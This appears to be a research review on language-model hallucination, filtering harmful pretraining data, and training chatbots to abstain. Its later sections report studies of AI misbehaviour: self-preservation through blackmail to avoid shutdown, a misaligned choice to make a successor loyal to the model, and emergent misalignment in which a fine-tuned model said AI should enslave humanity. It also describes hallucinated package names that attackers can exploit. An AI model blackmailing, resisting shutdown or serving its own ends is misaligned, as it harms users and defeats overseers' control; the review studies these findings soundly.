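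Varied wording also seems to protect what a model already knows. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one new fact and then ten more. When they taught the later ten by repeating plain statements, the model answered questions about the first fact correctly only 8% to 9% of the time. When they used varied examples, the model could still use the first fact. How they taught the first fact made little difference.

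### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers can also try to improve accuracy after pretraining by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a much smaller set of examples). *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies from 2024, one of them by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on even correct facts could make a model less accurate on short questions if those facts were unfamiliar to it.

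One explanation is that the examples teach a habit as well as a fact. Suppose a model has no information about a minor Victorian architect, and a developer trains it to reply with the architect's correct birth year. Before this training, the model gave the correct year no higher probability than many others. It may therefore learn to give a specific year whenever someone asks about an unfamiliar person, including people who weren't in the examples.

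Newman and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in longer answers. They compared fine-tuning on text from Wikipedia with fine-tuning on text that the model had written itself, which is less accurate but more familiar to the model. Their best method worked as follows:

1. They asked the model for ten biographies of each of about 7,200 people and split the results into short claims.
2. They ran each claim through the model and used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether it was true. They had trained the probe on claims about 250 other people, checked against Wikipedia.
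3. They deleted the claims that the probe rejected and had another model join the rest into a new biography. If no claims were left, they used a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person.
4. They fine-tuned the original model on the results.

They then asked for biographies of 932 new people and counted the claims that each person's Wikipedia page supported. These are the results for Mistral-7B, a small chatbot model:

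| Fine-tuning text | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training the model on its own filtered text made it much more accurate than training it on Wikipedia, but it also wrote a sixth as much and declined to answer more than a quarter of the time. For each person, it went from roughly 18 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones to about 6 supported and 2 unsupported. That change helps someone who will rely on every sentence, but is less useful to a researcher who wants leads and intends to check them.

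About half of the improvement came with the shorter answers and more frequent abstentions, and didn't depend on choosing true claims. Keeping claims at random raised the supported share by 24 points, compared with 47 for the probe. Newman and colleagues limited every version of the training text to the same number of claims, so length doesn't explain why the probe did better than the other filters. The probe may have chosen safer claims, however, since those that only it accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia check accepted.

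The pattern was similar for two other models and for two other subjects, medical terms and the plots of books and films. In one case, fine-tuning on Wikipedia reduced the supported share of Llama 2's claims about plots from 47% to 26%. The probe's advantage over checking the model's text against Wikipedia ranged from almost nothing to about 8 points. It was generally largest for the subjects that appear least often on the web, which fits the idea that unfamiliar facts cause the errors.

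This method helps a model use information it already has, but adds no new information. If a model has no information about a subject, training on its own text can at most teach it to decline questions about that subject.

### Larger models and recall

A larger model can store more, so it should need to guess less often. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and checked the results automatically. The quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve:

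recall = *S*(*a* + *b* log *N* + *c* log *F*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *F* is how often the topic appears in the training data, *S* is the S-shaped function, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the results. A model with more parameters can therefore recall references on less common topics. Because the curve is S-shaped, enlarging a model helps little with topics that are still far too rare for it or that it already knows well, and most with those in between.

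Model size and topic frequency explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families. The figure is presumably higher within a family because its models share training data and methods. The results fit Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references because they lack the capacity to store them all.

Compressing a model can undo some of this gain. Developers often store each parameter less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 had almost no effect on the facts stored, but that using 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. They used only one compression method, and others may do better, but anyone who plans to run a compressed model should measure its accuracy after compression.

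### Errors that lead to more errors

Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that larger models are less reliable in that their accuracy declines faster over the course of an answer. The study covers open models of up to 32 billion parameters with their reasoning modes turned off. On LongFact++, one of its main tests, it uses web searches to check claims.

On that test, about 63% of the claims at the start of answers by Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, were unsupported. By the end, the rate had risen to about 72%, a relative increase of 14%. For Qwen3-32B, which has about fifty times as many parameters, the rate rose from about 11% to 28%, a relative increase of 153%. Accuracy fell more steeply in the larger model, but the end of its answers was still far more accurate than the start of the smaller model's.

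Measuring the decline in relative terms exaggerates the difference. On a test of biographies, 97% of the smallest model's opening claims were unsupported, so its error rate could have risen by only 3% even if every later claim had been false. Over whole answers, the share of supported claims rose with model size from 9% to 65% on the biographies and from 37% to 75% on LongFact++.

There is still evidence that one error leads to another. In Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. The increase was 8% in the smallest model and 71% in the largest, where about 29% of claims were unsupported after a supported claim and about 50% after an unsupported one. Harder topics could explain some of this, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both kinds of claim.

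Chakrabarti also intervened at points where a model's predictions diverged sharply from those of a stronger one, lowering the probability of the tokens on which the two models' disagreement was unusual. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. It isn't a practical remedy, since anyone who has the stronger model could use that model instead. But the result suggests that some errors late in an answer come from committing to an earlier mistake rather than from missing knowledge.

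### Things that don't exist

Size helps least when a question concerns something that doesn't exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as written. Some asked for something mathematically impossible. Others asked the model to use a software package or feature that sounded real but wasn't, such as a JavaScript package called "dotenv-vault-lite". The right response was to point out the problem. The table gives the share of requests for which the models instead wrote code or made claims with no basis in reality:

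| Type of request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 requests | 77% | 51% | 40% |
| Impossible tasks | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible names that don't exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, treated every made-up JavaScript and Rust package as real. For "dotenv-vault-lite" it supplied installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that chatbots tend to accept, then wait for programmers to install it.

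The 85% figure comes from only 22 requests to five models, and in each case the user had already named the package as if it were real. The study included none of the leading closed models, such as Claude or GPT-6. The larger models were also newer on average, so some of the apparent benefit of size may come from better training. Two OpenAI models from the same family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, allow a fairer comparison. Both failed on 46% of all requests. The larger one failed slightly less often on impossible tasks (26% compared with 30%) and about as often on made-up names (80% compared with 79%).

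The training data probably explains this. Textbooks and lecture notes explain why certain algorithms are impossible, and a larger model can remember more of them. Hardly anyone writes that a particular package doesn't exist, so a model has to infer this from never having seen the name, but the names of real, obscure packages are almost as rare. The models did much better when the name itself contained a clue. They fell for misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time, compared with 94% for made-up JavaScript packages with ordinary-looking names.

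The wording of a request mattered too. Requests for an example for internal documentation failed 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone who said they were learning the language. Overall, differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in results, while differences between models explained 15%.

One large model, MiniMax-M3 (428 billion parameters), did noticeably better on made-up packages, accepting only half of the JavaScript and Rust ones. It reasons at length before answering, and on 28 of the study's 361 requests, including eight that could have been fulfilled, it used up its output limit without giving an answer.

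## Removing harmful text from training data

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that filtering training text for quality made models produce toxic text more often. Part of the reason may be that books score well for quality but also contain a lot of swearing and sex. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers therefore needs a separate filter for harm.

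### Building a harm filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how they built a filter at Anthropic to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. They defined the categories in a written policy on which information counts as harmful. The line is hard to draw because the same chemistry can help a student or a poisoner.
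2. They collected labelled examples. They had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions served as harmless examples. For harmful ones, they gave weapons-related questions to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.
3. They built classifiers using six methods, from matching a list of weapons-related names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document.
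4. They chose a threshold. The classifier gives each document a score, and the filter removes every document that scores above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also discards more harmless text.
5. They scanned the whole corpus, read samples of the flagged text, and trained new models from scratch on what was left.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the labelled examples best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) But Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94, so Chen and colleagues used it instead.

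They also combined the two in a two-step filter. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, the opposite of what they wanted. They suggest that real web pages may differ too much from the synthetic examples. A high score on labelled examples is therefore not enough to show that a filter works. The developer also has to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

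Scanning can take little computing if most documents never reach the classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of dangerous biology, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first searched each document for a list of specialised terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. Running a classifier on the rest took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

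Developers rarely publish this much detail, and some filter for only a few kinds of harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data, and lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

### What a filter misses and what it wrongly removes

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a filter removes 95% of the harmful tokens but also 1% of the harmless ones.

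| | Harmful tokens | Harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10 billion | 9,990 billion |
| Removed | 9.5 billion | about 100 billion |
| Kept | 500 million | about 9,890 billion |

The filter cuts the harmful share of the corpus from one token in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. But 500 million harmful tokens remain, enough to fill about 5,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. About 91% of what the filter removes is harmless, because harmless text is so much more common than harmful text.

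A second classifier can recover much of the harmless text that the first one flagged. If it restores 90% of the flagged harmless tokens and 1% of the flagged harmful ones, the loss of harmless text falls from 100 billion tokens to 10 billion. The harmful text left in the corpus rises only from 500 million tokens to 595 million.

Losing even 1% of the harmless text can matter, because the losses are concentrated in subjects close to the harmful one. A weapons filter, for example, is much more likely to discard a paper on vaccines than a recipe for soup. Chen and colleagues therefore paid particular attention to their models' scores in chemistry and biology.

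### Toxicity filters and their side effects

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two public text collections. For some versions they removed every document that scored above a certain level on Perspective API, the toxicity classifier. Stricter filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising it and generally worse at answering questions. These are the results on question answering for models trained on C4, a collection of web pages:

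| Toxicity score above which documents were removed | Text kept | Change in question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest the models may have done worse simply because they had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept only 73% of the same collection improved question answering by 1.2%, and removing the *least* toxic 8% of the text improved it by 1.7%.

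A model that can't recognise abuse is less useful for moderating a forum, and it may also be harder to train not to be abusive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. They varied 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25%.

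They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One of these was steering, in which researchers find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies toxic text and push the model away from it as it writes. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from a test that includes abuse of minority groups:

| Method used after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
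|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without further treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text, but it was less toxic with every treatment in the table. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less effect on everything else. The benefit of steering was greatest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and it shrank at higher proportions.

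The figure of 2.6 is less impressive because strong steering also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering had little of this effect. The models were also very small by current standards, and Perspective API did the scoring, so the experiment provides little evidence about polite but dangerous answers. It does show that a developer can't judge a toxicity filter by testing the base model alone, since the filter that produces the least toxic base model may not produce the least toxic chatbot.

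### Removing knowledge of weapons

Filters have worked better against specialised knowledge. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and the other on an equal amount of unfiltered text, then gave them multiple-choice questions related to weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Scores on code, prose and general academic subjects didn't fall significantly.

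That is a modest effect on a model that knew little about the subject to begin with. Some of the remaining 5.8 points may not reflect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the biology part of the same public question set, so they left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version of the test, in which the model doesn't see the options side by side.

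O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the listed terms, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining data. On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability in other subjects. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which helped run the study, mentions slight losses on general academic questions with the strictest filter. It concludes that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

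The main advantage of removing knowledge from a model is that it is hard to restore. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which often undoes its training to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of papers on the dangerous subjects, and the models still knew less than an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly undid a competing safeguard they had added after pretraining. A determined attacker could train for longer, but would need suitable documents. The researchers spent more than $200,000 creating the set of papers and questions for these tests.

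The filter made much less difference when the prompt contained the dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts, but when they were given the abstracts, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A chatbot that can search the web could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that runs its own model could use this by giving vetted researchers access to a database that other users can't reach.

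### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject from training data. A news report on the war in Syria may contain two sentences about a skin disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report. Models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model still learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

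In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered medical text one token at a time, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier scored each token using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They either replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder or left them visible without training the model to predict them.

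Researchers measured the effect of filtering medical text from training data by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered version would need about one-thirtieth as much computing to match a model trained with whole documents filtered out, and less than one seven-thousandth as much to match one trained with single tokens replaced. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, which is close to medicine, but not in more distant subjects.

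The models trained on filtered data had learned very little medicine, but they still answered medical questions. One answer included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A filter meant to prevent harm can therefore cause factual errors, unless the developer also trains the model to decline questions about the missing subject.

Training a model to refuse medical questions was easier after single-token filtering, even though the model had been trained on little medical text. After the same refusal training, the model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens declined medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

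Rathi and Radford think that the model learns to refuse when the input contains words it was never trained on. Refusal learned this way wouldn't work for toxicity, because abusive sentences consist mostly of words that also appear in harmless training text. It also wouldn't let a developer set different rules for two subjects that the filter had removed. The filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects, but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

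### Why behaviour is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits these results. Knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees them is unlikely to work it out. Being abusive, or going along with a harmful request, requires no such knowledge. The studies behind this hypothesis used different models and tests. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better than unfiltered models.

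Many harmful answers combine things that are harmless on their own. A chatbot can encourage a man to believe that his pharmacist is poisoning him using only sympathy, praise for his vigilance and information about how people keep secrets from their families. It could learn all of this from novels and advice columns. Flattery is just as hard to filter out, because the same words of praise are appropriate when someone has done good work, and removing every example of sympathy or praise would make the chatbot much worse.

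Image generators provide more direct evidence. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image models after removing every picture that any of its automated judges flagged as suspicious. The models still produced unsafe images, at rates of 9.6% in one version and 23.1% in another. The paper attributes this mainly to the models' ability to combine elements of safe pictures. Language models may differ in degree, but they also combine familiar parts in new ways.

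Harmful content can also come from the user, and filtering the training data cannot remove what a user types. If someone describes a delusion in detail, for example, the chatbot can give a harmful answer just by agreeing.

### Harm introduced by later training

Later training can also introduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples look innocent. *DataShield* (2026) reports tests in which researchers fine-tuned chatbots on collections of everyday instructions, after removing the fifth of the examples that seemed most likely to weaken the model's safety training. In one case, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 complied with rose from 12.75% to 60%. The damage depended on both the model and the data. Another set of everyday instructions had little effect on Llama 3's safety but badly damaged Qwen2.5's.

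Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can have much broader effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. A summary by Nature Asia gives the main results. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave "misaligned" answers, meaning answers at odds with human interests, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice.

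After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They call this emergent misalignment. Filtering GPT-4o's pretraining data could not have removed the cause, because the insecure code was introduced during fine-tuning. Filtering the fine-tuning data for violence or abuse wouldn't have caught it either, since the examples contained only code.

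The apparent purpose of the code matters. When researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. One explanation is that a model trained to sabotage its users' code takes on the character of someone who would do that, and keeps that character in other situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this view. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that was already in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

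According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects, so this explanation is not settled. The measured rates also change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 20% figure therefore applies to one model and one set of questions, and is not a typical rate.

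Small amounts of bad data can still do damage, and so can data that passes a safety screen. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot should repeat the safety tests afterwards, including on subjects the new data doesn't cover.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

If a model draws on characters from its training data, developers could give it better ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared this approach with filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and told them to act as an AI assistant. Each test situation offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model rather than to its developers.

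Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well reduced it to 9%, although these made up only about 1% of the training data. The researchers had based the documents on the test questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which they had written no documents.

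Part of the difference remained after post-training. When the prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The added documents lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points and did not prevent emergent misalignment. The models were also tested by choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than what a chatbot does in a long conversation.

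Anthropic has used a similar method on Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where an AI could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Further training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what its pretraining data led it to expect of an AI, much of which probably came from science fiction.

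Training a model on documents that describe its intended behaviour can also affect what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

A few contrary examples can greatly weaken the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning crews to trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples instead favoured profit over the charter, it did so only 13% of the time. Both versions of the model endorsed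 the charter about equally in conversation, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed the difference.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. A model trained on text about these two rules followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that wasn't. For a second, smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models learned the other five rules fully from the fine-tuning examples, with or without training on the charter text.

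## Training a chatbot to say when it does not know

The minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derived applies to base models, because pretraining leads them to guess. In post-training, a developer can reduce errors below this minimum by rewarding "I don't know" and accepting that this makes the model less well calibrated.

Abstaining doesn't require a large model. In a 2025 post, Kalai and colleagues note that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Chatbots still make things up after extensive post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is largely because developers choose and tune their models by test scores, and most tests reward guessing.

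### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *q* of being right, giving it earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small *q* is. A random guess at someone's birthday is right only about once in 365 tries, but over thousands of such questions the correct guesses add up.

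If each wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score from answering is:

*q* − *L*(1 − *q*)

This is above zero only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer in homework help and 100 in medical diagnosis. Instead of penalising errors, a test can give credit for "I don't know". If that response earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, the best strategy is the same as with a penalty of 3.

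### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply containing made-up facts could score 5 or 6.

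They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave each model only the question, then repeated the test with a note saying that only right answers earned credit, so the model should guess if unsure:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
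| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

On the usual version of the test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. It had also mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right.

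Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple remedy for hallucination:

1. They asked a model the same question twice, separately.
2. They showed the model both answers and asked whether they were consistent.
3. If so, they used the first answer. Otherwise, they recorded "I don't know".

A model asked the same question twice will usually repeat a fact it has learned, but it is more likely to give two different answers if it is guessing. The table shows the effect on four leading models in February 2026. The numbers of wrong answers are approximate and were calculated from the published scores.

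| Without the rule → with it | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The rule lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With Gemini 3 Pro, it lost 10 right answers but avoided 19 wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. But the rule more than doubles the work per question, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

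This is good evidence that accuracy scores reward the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination those scores cause. Developers can ignore the incentive, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy. Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI, and their argument moves some of the blame from developers to testers.

### Putting the scoring in the question

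A model can't adjust to an undisclosed penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, which state the scoring in the prompt. For example, if a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns half a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

With open rubrics, the two-answer rule improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). Abstaining is pointless at a penalty of 0, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%, so even a developer who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to adopt the method.

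Open rubrics also expose overconfidence. Without the two-answer rule, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by declining every question, even though the prompt specified how confident they needed to be to answer.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of open rubrics, which is that real users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be. Someone who asks how many people a lift can hold won't add that a wrong answer loses 99 points. A model could do well on open rubrics by obeying the threshold stated in the prompt, yet still guess when a prompt doesn't state one. Tests that apply a suitable penalty without stating it could measure whether a model recognises when errors are serious, but someone would have to decide how serious each error is. Scoring every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also doesn't account for useful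 hedges such as "I would guess".

### Have the tests changed?

Some evaluators have begun to give credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that the company's combined Intelligence Index now includes two results from AA-Omniscience, with accuracy counting for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. But HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that makes up another 10%, still gives credit only for right answers. Raschka's *aa intelligence index* lists the nine tests in the current version, most of which cover coding, science and office work.

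The 5% is enough to discourage some guessing. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 AA-Omniscience questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Replacing one abstention with a right answer would add about 0.06 points to its index, while a wrong answer would subtract 0.10. Guessing would therefore raise its expected index only if the guess were at least 63% likely to be right.

The formula works badly for the strongest models because the hallucination rate leaves out right answers. Suppose a model gives 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones and abstains 9 times, which is close to Claude Fable 5.2's result. If it answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.14 because its 12 errors would be a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this problem.

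### Training on examples of abstention

The most direct way to teach a chatbot to abstain is to find questions it can't answer reliably and fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to them. A method called R-Tuning asks the model each question several times before training and relabels those on which it seems uncertain.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared R-Tuning with several other methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small chatbot model, on questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search queries, and tested it on other questions from the same collection:

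| Training method, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain if uncertain | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Example answers only | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Examples of abstention (R-Tuning) | 24.8 | 18.4 | 56.8 |
| Pairs of better and worse replies | 28.7 | 40.6 | 30.7 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 |
| Reward with a penalty for wrong answers (TruthRL) | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
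| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

Training only on example answers made the model stop declining to answer, presumably because every question in the examples was answered. R-Tuning cut wrong answers by two-thirds, but it also cut right answers by more than a third.

R-Tuning did much more harm on a different kind of test. The original model had answered 82% of multiple-choice science questions correctly. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 88% and got only 10% right, losing more than four right answers for each wrong one it avoided. A developer who checked only the number of wrong answers would see this as a success. The model had learned to abstain on a collection of questions it often got wrong, and it then also abstained on questions it could answer.

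To check whether a model declines too often, a tester can repeat the questions it declined, tell it to guess, and count how many guesses are right. If 60% are right, the model was too cautious for a wrong-answer penalty of 1, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%, but not for a penalty of 3, which sets it at 75%. The check should cover subjects and question formats that the training didn't.

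### Penalising wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question and a grader gives each one a reward. Training then makes replies with rewards above the group's average more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, the model learns to guess. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, it stopped abstaining altogether, but it also gave many more right answers.

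TruthRL trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 55 to about 12 in every 100, but also reduced its right answers by about 4 in every 100. It worked less well for Qwen2.5-7B, which after training abstained on 83 questions in every 100 and answered 12 correctly, down from 23.

Gao and colleagues attribute such losses to an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining earns a higher reward than being wrong in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has had much practice at finding right answers. In the worst case, the model soon abstained on every question. All the replies in each group then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from and could not recover. *Abstention as an Action Can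 Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about the same kind of collapse.

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, changes the reward for abstaining according to whether the model can answer the question. If at least one reply in the group is right, abstaining is penalised as heavily as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns the full reward. For half of the questions in the first stage of training, only right answers earn a reward, which encourages the model to keep trying to answer. When all the questions in that stage used this reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

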